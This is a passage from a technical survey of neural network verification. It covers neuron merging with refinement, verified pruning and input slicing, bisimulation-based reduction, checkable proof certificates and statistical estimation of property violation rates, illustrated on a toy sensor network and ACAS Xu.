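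The experiments also compared two ways to start: merging as far as possible, or merging only until the merged network violates the property on one of a set of sample inputs. Merging as far as possible was almost always faster, although the authors had expected the more cautious start to be better.

### Merging neurons that behave alike on data

The rules above use only the weights, so they can merge neurons that behave very differently, like the first two neurons of N. *DeepAbstract* (Ashok, Hashemi and colleagues, 2020) instead groups neurons by their behaviour. It runs sample inputs through the network, records each neuron's outputs, and uses k-means clustering to group neurons with similar outputs. Each group keeps one representative, which retains its incoming weights and takes over the outgoing weights of the whole group.

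The resulting network usually stays closer to the original, but it is not an over-approximation. If the two sensors agree in every sample, the first two neurons of N always output 0 on the samples and look identical. Merging them into the first gives 2·ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x1 + x2 − 3), which outputs 0 at (0, 1), where N outputs 1.

To transfer a proof back to the original network, Ashok and colleagues widen the bounds by the distance between each neuron and its representative, measured on the sample inputs. In the example this distance is 0, even though the two networks differ elsewhere in the square. A robustness proof has to cover every input around a sample, so distances measured only at the samples don't seem enough to justify the transfer.

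Their test used a digit classifier with six layers of 300 neurons and the verifier DeepPoly. DeepPoly alone proved robustness around 197 of 200 images in 48 minutes. When merging removed 14.7% of the neurons, the whole procedure proved robustness around 195 images in 36 minutes. When merging removed 19.4%, DeepPoly still proved the smaller network robust around 196 images, but none of those proofs carried over to the original network. The method has no refinement loop to recover from this.

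### Freezing neurons

Liu, Xing and colleagues (2022) addressed two weaknesses of the 2019 method in *Abstraction and Refinement*. They showed that sorting neurons by their effect on the output is enough, so the network at most doubles in size instead of quadrupling. They also added a second way to remove a neuron, called *freezing*, which replaces it with a constant. The constant is the neuron's upper bound if the neuron raises the output and its lower bound if the neuron lowers it, and it becomes part of the next layer's biases.

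Freezing works well on N. The third neuron is always off on the unit square, so its upper bound is 0 and removing it loses nothing. The first neuron is at most 1, and freezing it as well gives

1 + ReLU(x2 − x1)

This is at most 2 on the square, a much better limit than the 4 that merging gave. It still doesn't prove that the output is at most 1.5, because the frozen network outputs 2 at (0, 1).

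The tool NARv repeatedly picks the neuron with the smallest estimated value, then merges or freezes it, whichever it estimates will lose less precision.

Liu and colleagues also found that the order of the steps matters. Suppose neurons a and b feed neurons c and d, all of which raise the output. The weights from a to c and from b to d are 1, and the other two are 0. Merging a with b first, then c with d, leaves a single connection with weight 1. Merging c with d first leaves one with weight 2, because the method takes the larger weights before adding them. Both results are over-approximations, but undoing the steps in the wrong order can produce a network that isn't one. NARv therefore records the dependencies between steps and undoes a step only when no other step depends on it.

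The table shows their results for a digit classifier with two layers of 256 neurons. Each row covers 25 robustness queries, each with a ten-hour limit.

| Largest change per pixel | Marabou alone: settled, average time | Marabou with NARv: settled, average time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 25, 60 s | 25, 100 s |
| 0.03 | 22, 7,085 s | 25, 972 s |
| 0.04 | 15, 17,063 s | 25, 2,458 s |
| 0.05 | 7, 28,465 s | 20, 8,057 s |

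NARv slowed Marabou down on the easiest queries but helped a great deal on the harder ones. With Planet, another complete verifier, it cut the average time by 54% to 78% in every reported comparison. On a network with six layers of 100 neurons that classifies small colour photographs, NARv raised the number of queries settled, out of 48, from 16 to 34 with Marabou and from 1 to 21 with Planet.

Liu and colleagues also compared NARv with the 2019 method on ACAS Xu, using Marabou for both. For the smallest input changes, NARv took 50 seconds on average, and the older method took 629 or 1,373 seconds depending on how it started. The original networks had 300 hidden neurons. The networks on which NARv settled its queries had between 210 and 271 on average, while those of the older method had between 684 and 887, more than twice as many as the originals.

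### Reusing earlier work

In the basic loop, the verifier starts from scratch after every refinement. *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (Elboher, Cohen and Katz, 2022) describes how it can reuse some of the information from earlier rounds.

Suppose the verifier finds no violation in the merged network when a certain merged neuron is on, and refinement then splits that neuron in two. For any input that turns both parts on, the merged neuron would also have been on, and the merged network's output would have been at least as high. The refined network therefore can't violate the property with both parts on, so the verifier can skip that case. This applies to neurons that raise the output, and the reverse holds for those that lower it. The verifier must also check that its other on/off choices match in the two networks, which requires changes to its code.

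Reusing results gave a modest gain over the 2019 method. On 1,080 ACAS Xu queries with a two-hour limit, it reduced timeouts from 125 to 102 and the average number of search states from 7.2 to 5.6, but the extra bookkeeping took nearly 10% of the running time.

### Raising the limit

*Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (Cohen, Elboher and colleagues, 2022) starts with an example in which merging can only waste time. The network computes 3·ReLU(10x) + 4·ReLU(x) for x between 20 and 21, and the property to prove is that its output is at most 800. The true maximum is 714. Merging the two neurons gives 7·ReLU(10x), which is never below 1,400. Every input is then a spurious counterexample, and refinement restores the original network.

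The tool CEGARETTE compensates for this by raising the limit. The merged network outputs at least 1,400 and the original at most 714, so merging adds at least 686 to the output. It is therefore enough to prove that the merged network's output stays below 800 + 686 = 1,486, which it does, since its maximum is 1,470.

But an upper bound of 714 on the original network already proves that its output is at most 800. In general, raising the limit in this way can never prove a property that the original network's upper bound does not already prove. Let u be that upper bound and l the lower bound on the merged network, with l greater than u. The tool raises the limit from c to c + l − u. If u is at most c, the property is already proved. If u is greater than c, the new limit is below l, so the merged network's output exceeds it on every input. Comparing the two networks' outputs at the same input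 would avoid the problem. In the example, the difference is 36x, which is at least 720.

The experiments used Marabou on the ACAS Xu networks and on three digit classifiers with 144 to 320 hidden neurons. CEGARETTE finished 2,674 robustness queries, and the 2019 method finished 1,618. Cohen and colleagues credit the raised limits, but the algebra suggests that the improvement came from computing good bounds. The ACAS Xu results fit this explanation, since CEGARETTE finished 397 queries with simple interval bounds, exactly as many as the 2019 method, and 851 of 900 with more precise symbolic bounds.

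### Whether merging is still worthwhile

Repeated refinement takes more computation than direct verification when the original query is easy, or when the property leaves too little room for the error that merging introduces. An engineer can't always tell in advance when this will happen. It is good to try a quick bound propagation on the original network first, since this would have settled the example from Cohen and colleagues immediately.

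The leading verifiers don't appear to merge neurons. Kaulen and colleagues reproduce the developers' descriptions of the seven tools ranked in the 2025 verification competition, and Ladner and colleagues do the same for the 13 tools of 2026. None of the descriptions mentions merging. Some use the word "abstraction", but in nnenum's, for example, it refers to simplified sets of values. Short descriptions could omit merging, but α,β-CROWN's developers list its components in detail, and all of them compute bounds, tighten bounds or split the problem.

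Splitting has an advantage over the basic merging loop because branch and bound keeps the parts of a proof it has already completed. When a proof fails on a merged network, the verifier usually has to start again on a larger one.

Results on ACAS Xu suggest that direct verification has become much faster. In 2019, Marabou with merging left 32 of 90 queries unsettled after 20 hours each, while the best tools of 2025 needed less than two minutes for any of the competition's ACAS Xu tasks. The tasks and hardware were different, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

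Most reported speed-ups from merging are relative to Marabou or Planet, neither of which took part in the 2025 or 2026 competition. None of the experiments combined merging with a current tool such as α,β-CROWN, so it is unclear whether merging would still help. For now, someone with a property to prove should probably try a current tool first.

Some recent research uses merging for other purposes. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) uses it in producing proofs that a separate program can check. The method merges neurons with similar bounds and adds their combined range to the next layer's bias. For example, a neuron that always outputs between 0.09 and 0.11 and has an outgoing weight of −5 contributes a range from −0.55 to −0.45. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) uses merged networks to look for a subset of the input values that is enough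 to guarantee a classification when the other values change slightly. This search can involve many queries about the same network, so a smaller network can save time repeatedly.

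## Shrinking a network without changing its verified behaviour

The merged networks in the previous section are used only in proofs, and the original network stays deployed. Engineers often want to deploy the smaller network instead, because devices such as drones have little memory and power. A network used only in a proof can be imprecise as long as its outputs cover every output the original can produce. The requirement for a replacement is stricter, because it has to give the same answers as the original, or answers within a stated distance of them.

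Ordinary pruning does not prove anything about how the smaller network behaves. *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) describes pruning as the optimisation problem of finding the network with the highest accuracy on a dataset within a given budget. Engineers typically delete connections with small weights, retrain the remaining network and test it. A good test result does not limit how much the pruned network's output can differ from the original's on any other input.

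### Neurons that never switch on

The third neuron of the running example N, ReLU(x1 + x2 − 3), receives at most −1 on the unit square and so is always off there. Deleting it leaves

R(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1)

R agrees with N at every point of the square, and it needs no retraining.

N and R agree on all inputs with x1 + x2 ≤ 3 and on no others. At (5, 4.8), the third neuron receives 6.8, so N outputs 0.2 + 6.8 = 7.0, while R outputs 0.2. The correct distance between the readings is 0.2, so the deletion happened to repair an error. But if the designers had included the third neuron to make impossibly high readings stand out, the deletion would have removed a safety feature, and the proof that N and R agree on the square would have been just as valid.

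Gokulanathan, Feldsher and colleagues (2019), in *Simplifying Neural Networks using Formal Verification*, looked for neurons that never switch on in the 45 ACAS Xu networks, which have 13,500 hidden neurons in total. They first ran 20,000 random inputs through each network and ruled out every neuron that switched on. For each of the 1,069 remaining neurons, the verifier Marabou then searched for an input that would make the neuron output at least 0.01. With a limit of four hours per neuron, it proved that no such input exists for 535 neurons, found one for 15, and ran out of time on the other 519.

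The 535 deleted neurons are 4% of the total, and the network that shrank the most lost about 10% of its neurons. Even a perfect verifier would have allowed at most 1,054 deletions, or 7.8%. These percentages may be low partly because the designers of ACAS Xu had already tried to keep the networks small.

Gokulanathan and colleagues describe the smaller networks as completely equivalent to the originals, but their test would also allow the removal of a neuron that sometimes outputs 0.005. Changing the threshold made little difference to the results, so this discrepancy is probably unimportant in practice.

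### Other neurons that can go

A neuron that is always on can also be removed. It passes its input through unchanged, so the next layer can compute the same sum directly from the previous layer. However, this adds connections that skip a layer. In a network with 50 neurons per layer, an always-on neuron has 100 connections, and bypassing it can require 2,500. *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (2023) describes how to avoid these extra connections by replacing a group of always-on neurons with a smaller group whose biases are high enough to keep them on. In its example, two neurons replace three.

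In *Pruning and Slicing Neural Networks using Formal Verification*, Lahav and Katz (2021) also remove neurons whose effect later layers cancel out, and neurons that change a classifier's scores but never its label. The verifier checks such a neuron by comparing two copies of the network, one with the neuron replaced.

They also allow small errors. If a neuron's input z ranges from l to u, with l negative and u positive, the straight line closest to the ReLU is

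uz/(u − l) − lu/(2(u − l))

and it is never off by more than −lu/(2(u − l)). For N's first neuron, z = x1 − x2 ranges from −1 to 1, so the line is z/2 + 1/4 and the error is at most 1/4. The second neuron's line is −z/2 + 1/4. Replacing both neurons in R gives a network that outputs 0.5 for every input. The guarantee that it stays within 0.5 of N on the square is true, but the network is useless.

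Lahav and Katz prove that removing a neuron in this way adds at most its own error to any error already present in its input. Between layers, however, the weights multiply the errors. On ACAS Xu, removing always-on and always-off neurons had eliminated 4.2% of the neurons. Allowing an error of 0.001 per neuron raised this to 4.6% and guaranteed that the outputs change by at most 2.64. Allowing 0.01 raised it to only 4.9%, and the guaranteed limit grew to 525.1. Lahav and Katz note that their limits are far from tight, so the true errors may be much smaller.

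### Slicing the input region

Far more neurons become redundant when the input region is small. Lahav and Katz divided each of the five ACAS Xu input ranges into eight parts, which gives 8^5 = 32,768 boxes. Each box gets its own copy of the network, reduced for that box alone. At runtime, the system finds the box that contains the input and runs only that box's copy.

In a sample of 50 boxes, this removed 82.5% of the neurons on average. Most of these were always on or always off within the box, but 12.3 percentage points of the reduction came from neurons that affect the scores without changing the winning label. The copies therefore give the same advice as the original, but not necessarily the same scores.

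The same thing happens with N if we split both input ranges in half. In the square where x1 is at least 0.5 and x2 at most 0.5, N is x1 − x2 and needs no ReLU neurons. In the opposite square it is x2 − x1. The two squares along the diagonal still need both neurons. The ACAS Xu boxes varied similarly, with some copies becoming purely linear and another keeping 42% of its neurons.

Slicing reduces computation but requires more storage. With about 50 neurons per copy, the 32,768 copies would have around 1.7 million neurons in total, compared with 300 hidden neurons in the original. Slicing also doesn't suit images, because halving the range of every pixel in even a small picture produces an enormous number of boxes.

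### Networks that agree on every input

*Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction* (Prabhakar, 2021) gives a method whose guarantee holds for every input. A *bisimulation* sorts the neurons of each layer into groups. Neurons in the same group must have the same activation function, the same bias and the same total incoming weight from each group in the previous layer. In one example, two neurons that always have equal values feed a third neuron with weights 1 and 3, and a fourth with weights 2 and 2. Both totals are 4, so the third and fourth neurons are always equal too.

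The reduced network has one neuron per group. Prabhakar's Theorem 1 guarantees that it computes the same output as the original for every input, as long as the network's inputs and outputs stay separate.

This method cannot shrink N, because N's three neurons all have different incoming weights. It also should not delete the third neuron, which affects the output outside the square. But it can shrink D, the network for N minus the true distance, because D contains N's first two neurons twice. Merging each neuron with its duplicate cancels their outgoing weights of 1 and −1, which leaves D = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 3). Simple interval bounds now prove that D is 0 on the square, which previously required splitting the region.

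Prabhakar's algorithm starts with all the neurons of a layer in one group and splits any group that violates the conditions for a bisimulation. It finds the smallest network that bisimulation can produce, in polynomial time and without a verifier. Trained weights rarely match exactly, so large reductions are unlikely. *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes* (2026) reports a similar limit for a different kind of compression. Preserving a network's function exactly saved only a modest amount of file size, while allowing small deviations reduced the compressed size of the language model SmolLM2-360M by up to 23.4%.

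Approximate bisimulation lets the biases and total weights within a group differ by up to δ. Prabhakar's Theorem 2 limits the resulting change in the output of a network with k layers to

b((2a)^k − 1)/(2a − 1)

(The theorem as printed has 2/a in place of 2a, but the proof gives 2a.) For ReLU networks, a is the size of the widest layer times the largest weight, and b is at least δ. A network shaped like those of ACAS Xu has k = 7 and 50 neurons per hidden layer. If its largest weight is 1, then 2a = 100 and the limit is more than 10^12 times δ. Guaranteeing a change of at most 0.01 would require δ below 10^−14, which is almost the same as requiring exact equality. Prabhakar reports no experiments, and the theorem seems too pessimistic to be useful for deep networks.

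### Reductions for a single proof

Some of the largest reported reductions serve only to speed up verification. In *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification*, Ladner and Althoff (2023) start from an input region, often a small box around one image, and compute a range for each neuron. If a neuron barely varies within the region, they remove it and move its range into the next layer's biases, as in the proof-production example of the previous section. The reduced network then outputs a set of values that contains the original's output. It follows (their Theorem 1) that if this set never includes an unsafe output, the original network is safe throughout the region.

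The method works for ReLU and other common activation functions. It starts with a heavily reduced network and keeps more neurons each time the proof fails, up to the original network.

On three digit classifiers, an average of 5% to 15% of the neurons remained, and the reduced networks were precise enough to verify every image tested. On classifiers of small colour photographs, about 10% remained. On ACAS Xu, 61% remained, and the time to verify one property fell from 7.38 to 4.21 seconds.

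These reductions look much better than the 4% that Gokulanathan and colleagues achieved, but each reduced network is valid only within its own region. In a test with a simulated quadcopter, Ladner and Althoff could reuse a reduced controller for 60% of the remaining steps. For the others, the possible states extended beyond the region, so they had to go back to the original controller. The reduced network also has ranges as biases and outputs a range instead of a single number, so it cannot directly replace the original on a device.

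Removing neurons can also make a proof less precise. In *Fast SDP certification of neural networks*, Boyer et al. (2026) removed always-on neurons in verifiers based on semidefinite programming, a relatively computationally demanding form of optimisation. This more than halved the computing time of one verifier but weakened the bounds. The bounds weakened less when more of the neurons were always on.

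### Checking a pruned network afterwards

Engineers can also prune a network in the ordinary way and verify the result. If they can write down the property they need, they can prove it for the pruned network and ignore the original. *Verification of Neural Networks* (2020) proposes pruning networks so that they can be verified. Complete verifiers of the time mostly failed to handle networks with 896 neurons within ten minutes, but once enough neurons were removed, some of the verifiers could verify every network in the test.

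When nobody can write the property down, the original network can serve as the specification. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern et al., 2024) considers two versions of this. Two networks are *ε-equivalent* on a region of inputs if their outputs differ by less than ε everywhere in it, and *Top-1 equivalent* if they always choose the same label there. In the worst case, proving either is as hard as ordinary verification. A pruned network that passes either test will also repeat the original's mistakes, or come within ε of them.

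Their tool, VeryDiff, tracks the difference between the two networks layer by layer. Bounding the outputs of N and R separately, each between 0 and 1, would only show that they differ by at most 1. Comparing the networks neuron by neuron shows that the first two neurons cancel and the third contributes 0 on the square, so the difference is exactly 0. On pruned networks that classify particle jets for CERN's Large Hadron Collider, VeryDiff's median speed-up over α,β-CROWN was more than 300-fold. But tracking differences did not help to prove Top-1 equivalence, and Teuber and colleagues argue that this limitation is fundamental.

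Li and colleagues require the outputs to be within ε of each other only on a stated share of the region. This distinguishes a pruned network whose outputs differ by more than ε on 0.5% of inputs from one whose outputs do so on 10%, whereas a strict test would fail both. They put linear bounds on the difference between the networks, then use Bernstein's inequality, which takes variance into account, to estimate the share of the region where the difference stays within ε. In their one-dimensional illustration, this raises the guaranteed share from 13.9% to 23.6%. Calculating the share directly from the same linear bounds gives 77.8%, so the inequality can still greatly underestimate it.

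### A proof that a simpler program can check

A verifier can have bugs, so it is safer if it also produces a certificate that a separate, simpler program can check. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes the usual certificate as a tree that copies the verifier's case splits. Each branch ends with a list of multipliers showing that the remaining linear constraints contradict each other.

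For the property "R is at most 1.5", the tree has two branches, x1 ≥ x2 and x2 ≥ x1. In the first, R = x1 − x2, so a counterexample would need

x1 − x2 > 1.5, 1 ≥ x1 and x2 ≥ 0

Multiplying each inequality by 1 and adding them gives 1 > 1.5, which is false. The second branch works the same way with x1 and x2 swapped. The verifier must search for the split and the multipliers, but the checker only has to do the addition. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) uses exact fractions for this step and proves that a contradiction in d dimensions never needs more than d + 1 inequalities. In this example, d is 2 and the proof uses three inequalities.

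This certificate concerns R, and the property we want to prove concerns N. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* therefore combines two proofs:

- If the reduced network has no counterexample, neither does the original.
- The reduced network has no counterexample.

For reductions like those of Ladner and Althoff, the checker can confirm the first statement by recalculation. The remaining weights must match those in the original network, and the range added to each bias must equal the removed neurons' ranges times their outgoing weights. In N, the third neuron's range contains only 0, so the output's bias must stay the same. The checker doesn't have to decide which neurons to remove, so it can be simple and use exact arithmetic, even if that makes it slow.

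Certificates can become very large because the tree may grow exponentially with the number of neurons. A smaller network should give a smaller tree, but the 2025 work describes only the design and leaves implementation and testing for later.

### Why a smaller network does not recognise unfamiliar inputs

The proof that R can replace N covers only the unit square, but R does not check whether an input lies there. It processes (5, 4.8) just as it processes (0.8, 0.4), without warning that the first is out-of-distribution (OOD). Removing the third neuron also removed a clue that a monitor might have used, because N outputs 7.0 on (5, 4.8), a value it never produces on the square, whereas R outputs 0.2, which looks normal. Exact bisimulation does cover OOD inputs, but it guarantees only that the smaller network treats them as the original does, even where the original is wrong.

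For N, a separate check that both readings lie between 0 and 1 would be enough to keep R within the region where the proof applies. Any system that deploys a network reduced for a particular region should have such a check. A range check is much less useful for images, because a photograph of thick fog has pixel values in the normal range and would pass.

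## Measuring how often a property fails

A verifier reports that the property "N is at most 0.5" is false on the unit square, and would give the same answer whether N exceeded 0.5 on a quarter of the square or on one input in a billion. For many systems, how often the property fails decides whether the network is good enough to use. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a network that recognises objects in a car's path. Any such network will probably make some mistakes, but the manufacturer still has to decide whether to deploy it.

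A yes/no answer doesn't help anyone choose between imperfect networks either. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) mentions an ACAS Xu property that 34 of the 45 networks violate. A verifier returns the same verdict for all 34, even if some fail far more often than others. Certification standards also often require an estimate of the probability of failure, as *Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation* (2025) notes.

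### The violation rate

*Quantitative verification* measures how often a property fails. Let D be a probability distribution over the inputs that satisfy the precondition. The *violation rate* is the probability that an input drawn from D produces an output that breaks the output condition.

If D is uniform, the violation rate is the share of the region's area (or volume) on which the property fails. The counterexamples to "N is at most 0.5" form two triangles in corners of the unit square, each with area 0.125, so the violation rate is exactly 25%.

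The same network has a different violation rate under a different distribution. For example, if the two sensors' readings differ by more than 0.5 only 1% of the time in operation, the rate is 1%.

### Splitting the region into safe and unsafe pieces

Marzari and colleagues compute the rate exactly by running a complete verifier twice on each region. The first run searches for an input that violates the property, and the second for an input that satisfies it. If the region contains no violations, it adds nothing to the rate. If it contains only violations, the whole region counts toward the rate. If it contains both kinds of input, the algorithm halves the region and repeats the procedure on each half.

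Halving the unit square in both directions gives four smaller squares. N never exceeds 0.5 in the two that lie along the diagonal x1 = x2, so they are safe. The other two are mixed. Dividing each mixed square into four gives one safe square, one unsafe square and two mixed ones (ignoring points where N is exactly 0.5, which have no area). In total, 62.5% of the area is now safe, 12.5% is unsafe and 25% is undecided, so the violation rate is between 12.5% and 37.5%.

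Each further round halves the undecided area but doubles the number of undecided squares. After seven rounds, 128 squares are undecided and the rate is known to within 0.4 percentage points. The process never ends over the real numbers, because the lines where N is exactly 0.5 always cut through some squares. Marzari and colleagues therefore count points on a grid. If coordinates have two decimal places, the unit square has 10,201 grid points, and N exceeds 0.5 at 2,550 of them, or 24.998%.

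With more inputs, the boundary between safe and unsafe can pass through many more boxes. For d inputs, halving the undecided volume takes roughly 2^(d−1) times as many boxes, which is 16 times for the five inputs of ACAS Xu and 512 times for ten inputs. In the experiments, the exact count on networks with two hidden layers of 32 neurons took three to four hours with two inputs and didn't finish within 24 hours with five or ten.

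For larger problems, Marzari and colleagues propose a randomised method called CountingProVe. It samples some violations, splits the region at their median so that each side holds about half of the violations, and continues with one side chosen at random. When the remaining region is small enough for an exact count, it scales that count up to estimate the total for the whole region. For N, the median of x1 among the violations is about 0.5. The violation rate in either half of the square is 25%, so a single split gives the right estimate.

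An unlucky choice of sides can make the estimate too high. CountingProVe therefore multiplies each estimate by 2^−β and keeps the lowest of t runs as a lower bound. Each run's result exceeds the true rate with probability at most 2^−β, so all t results exceed it with probability at most 2^−βt. With the paper's settings, β = 0.02 and t = 350, this is 2^−7, or about 0.8%. Running the same procedure on the safe inputs gives an upper bound. For one ACAS Xu network, the two bounds were 2.35% and 5.22%. Either bound can fail, so the guaranteed confidence in the whole interval is about 98.4%, slightly below the 99% the paper gives.

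### Stopping once the bounds are good enough

An assurer rarely needs the exact rate. Two rounds of splitting are enough to show that N's rate is below 40%. Boetius, Leue and Sutter build on this idea in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024). Their tool keeps a lower and an upper bound on the rate, computes linear bounds for many boxes at once, and splits the most probable undecided boxes first. D can be any distribution for which the probability of a box is easy to calculate, including normal distributions and many models with dependent variables.

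The bounds are certain except for rounding errors, which the tool ignores. In a study of ACAS Xu's robustness, the tool took 21 seconds on average, while an earlier tool had taken 33 minutes on faster hardware. On a harder set based on census data, with one to eight inputs, it solved seven of the eight problems within an hour.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, choose the splits by sampling inputs near the boundary between safe and unsafe, fitting a regression tree that separates the two, and using the tree's leaves as the new boxes. For nine ACAS Xu networks with normally distributed inputs, this left a gap of 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points between the bounds after at most six and a half minutes. Plain branch and bound timed out after two hours on all nine, but that baseline always halved the longest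 side of a box, and Boetius and colleagues had already found a better rule.

The results were much weaker for a network with nine inputs that controls the landing of a simulated rocket. The gap ranged from 8 to 65 percentage points, partly because the experiment stopped splitting boxes with a probability below 0.1%. We can learn almost nothing about whether the rocket is safe from a gap of 65 points.

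*Preimage approximation* works backwards from the outputs. *Out of the Shadows* (2025) carries the set of unsafe outputs back through the network to enclose every input that could produce one. The paper uses this enclosure to speed up yes/no verification, but the probability that an input falls inside it is also an upper bound on the violation rate. For N, two squares with sides of 0.5 enclose the two triangles, so the rate under uniform inputs is at most 50%. The enclosure doesn't depend on D, so if an engineer later learns that only 2% of operational inputs fall in those squares, the bound drops to 2% without reanalysing the network.

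Some methods give up the guarantee. The method in *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation* (Zhang and Wiklicky, 2026) divides the possible values into cells and tracks the probability of each cell from layer to layer. It treats the values within a cell as equally likely, so the result describes an average case and is not a safe bound. Suppose the cells are squares with sides of 0.5, and every real input lies in one square, close to its corner at (1, 0). If the property fails near that corner but holds in half of the square, the analysis would spread the inputs evenly over the square and estimate a violation rate of 50%, when the true rate is 100%.

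### Counting the solutions of a formula

*Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019) counts the inputs that violate a property in *binarized* networks, whose weights are all 1 or −1 and whose neurons output one of two values. Its tool, NPAQ, translates the network and the condition for a violation into one formula with true/false variables, so that every violating input corresponds to a solution.

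Counting the solutions of a formula is called *model counting*. Zhang, Ge and Ma (2020), in *Counting the Number of Solutions to Constraints*, give the example "(p or not q) and (q or not p)", which has two solutions, one with both variables true and one with both false. Translating a network into a formula adds helper variables, which can inflate the count. In an example from the NPAQ paper, only one pair of bits satisfies x1 + x3 ≥ 2, but the translated formula has two solutions because a helper variable can take either value. NPAQ therefore counts solutions that differ only in their helper variables as one.

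The earlier encoding of 3-SAT as a network suggests why exact counting is hard. If a network violates its property exactly when every clause holds, each solution of the clauses is one violation, so counting the violations also counts the solutions. Baluta and colleagues use this kind of argument to prove that counting violations in binarized networks is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP. Computer scientists widely believe that counting solutions is much harder than finding one.

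Approximating the count to within a fixed factor is also hard. The estimate must be zero when there are no solutions and positive otherwise, so computing it would solve 3-SAT.

NPAQ relies on solvers that are fast on many practical formulas, though slow in the worst case. It adds random parity constraints to the formula, each of which rules out about half of the remaining solutions. Once few enough solutions remain, a solver lists them, and NPAQ scales up their number to estimate the original total. If 100 solutions remain after 20 constraints, the original formula had roughly 100 × 2^20 solutions, or 105 million.

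The result r satisfies

count/(1 + ε) ≤ r ≤ (1 + ε) × count

with probability at least 1 − δ. The experiments used ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, which is quite loose. An estimated violation rate of 10% then means a true rate between 5.6% and 18%, with 80% confidence. The estimates may be better than this in practice. On three formulas, tightening ε from 0.8 to 0.1 changed the count by only about 10%.

NPAQ solved 97.1% of 1,056 formulas within 24 hours each, including some with 2^96 possible inputs. But 26 of its 31 timeouts were on robustness questions, which had at most 75 million possible inputs each. The networks are small enough that a computer could run all of those inputs through them and get an exact answer, so model counting makes more sense for the larger input spaces.

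In the robustness results, too, a more accurate network had a higher violation rate. Baluta and colleagues flipped five pixels in black-and-white images of digits. The least accurate of four networks (76% accuracy) changed its label on 22% of the altered images, while the most accurate (88%) changed its label on 39%. The 39% figure is less reliable because NPAQ timed out on 17 of the 30 images.

### Estimating the rate from samples

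The simplest approach is to draw inputs from D, run the network and count the violations. If n independent samples give an observed rate p̂ and the true rate is p, Hoeffding's inequality states that

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²)

Estimating N's violation rate to within 0.01 at 95% confidence requires 18,445 samples, the smallest number that makes the right-hand side at most 0.05. About 4,600 of them would be violations.

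The number of samples needed doesn't depend on how many inputs or neurons the network has. This doesn't contradict the hardness results, because an estimate with an absolute error of 0.01 cannot distinguish a failure rate of zero from a rate of one in a billion.

Sampling also includes the deployed network's rounding errors if the tests run on the same hardware and software. Proofs usually leave these errors out because they assume exact arithmetic.

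Small rates need a different calculation. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no violation in n samples is (1 − p)^n. Setting p to one in a million and requiring this chance to be at most 5% gives n ≈ 3.0 million. So an engineer who sees no violation in 3.0 million samples can state with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million. (Using Hoeffding's inequality to estimate a rate within one in a million would take 1.8 trillion samples.)

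The engineer has to fix the number of samples in advance, because adding more after each failure until the test passes would invalidate the confidence level. A plan that allows one violation needs about 4.7 million samples. The zero-failure test is also strict, since a network with a true violation rate of one in ten million, ten times lower than required, fails it 26% of the time.

### Testing against a threshold

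*Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) reduces the number of samples by deciding only whether the rate is below a threshold θ. Its tool, PROVERO, is supposed to return "Yes" with probability at least 1 − δ if the rate is at most θ, and "No" with probability at least 1 − δ if it is above θ + η. Between θ and θ + η, either answer is acceptable.

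When the true rate is far from the threshold, a few samples are enough. To distinguish a rate of at most θ1 from one above θ2, PROVERO uses

n = (√(3θ1) + √(2θ2))² / (θ2 − θ1)² × ln(1/δ)

At 99% confidence, distinguishing 10% from 20% takes 642 samples, while distinguishing 10% from 10.1% takes about 4.6 million. N's rate of 25% is well above 20%, so 642 samples would almost certainly be enough to show that it exceeds 10%. PROVERO starts with widely separated values and moves them closer together only if the result is unclear. It divides the permitted error among the tests to keep the total below δ.

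The formula is flawed because it relies on a Chernoff bound that can fail when the margin is larger than the rate, and the paper applies that bound to any margin. For its largest networks, the paper sets θ and η to 0.001 and δ to 0.01. The first test takes about 16 samples and returns "No" after a single violation. For a network whose rate is exactly 0.001, this happens about 1.6% of the time, which is more than the 1% that δ allows. The flaw makes PROVERO reject some acceptable networks, but it doesn't weaken the guarantee behind a "Yes".

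PROVERO only needs to run the network, so it can handle much larger networks than the splitting methods can. The experiments covered 38 image classifiers, the largest with almost 50 million neurons, and measured how often small random changes to an image change its label. In one setting on the smaller networks, PROVERO used about 80,000 samples per image, 687 times fewer than direct estimation.

### Finding rare violations

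PROVERO took about 0.003 seconds per sample on the large image networks. At that speed, the 3.0 million samples needed for a failure rate of one in a million would take two and a half hours, and the 3.0 billion needed for one in a billion would take 104 days.

Webb and colleagues use *multilevel splitting*, which breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. It needs a score that rises as an input gets closer to violating the property. The method draws samples from D and keeps the 10% with the highest scores. It then copies these, moves the copies at random without letting their scores fall below the lowest score in that 10%, and again keeps the top 10%. Multiplying the shares kept in each round gives the estimated violation rate.

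For example, the property "N is at most 0.99" has a violation rate of one in 10,000 under uniform inputs, because N exceeds a limit c between 0 and 1 with probability (1 − c)². The levels would be about 0.684, 0.9, 0.968 and 0.99. N exceeds the first level on 10% of the square, and it exceeds each later level with probability 10% given that it exceeds the one before. Multiplying the four probabilities gives 0.1^4, or one in 10,000.

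For a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide, 172 of 500 properties were false. Multilevel splitting found violations of all 172, typically in about three seconds per property. Ordinary sampling took about three minutes and missed eight, even with 10 billion samples.

But the method has no guaranteed error bound for a given number of samples. The random moves may not explore the region well enough, and the method reports zero once its estimate falls below a preset minimum, so a result of zero does not prove that the property never fails.

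The table compares the largest or hardest tests reported for each method. The times come from different tasks and computers, so only large differences are meaningful.

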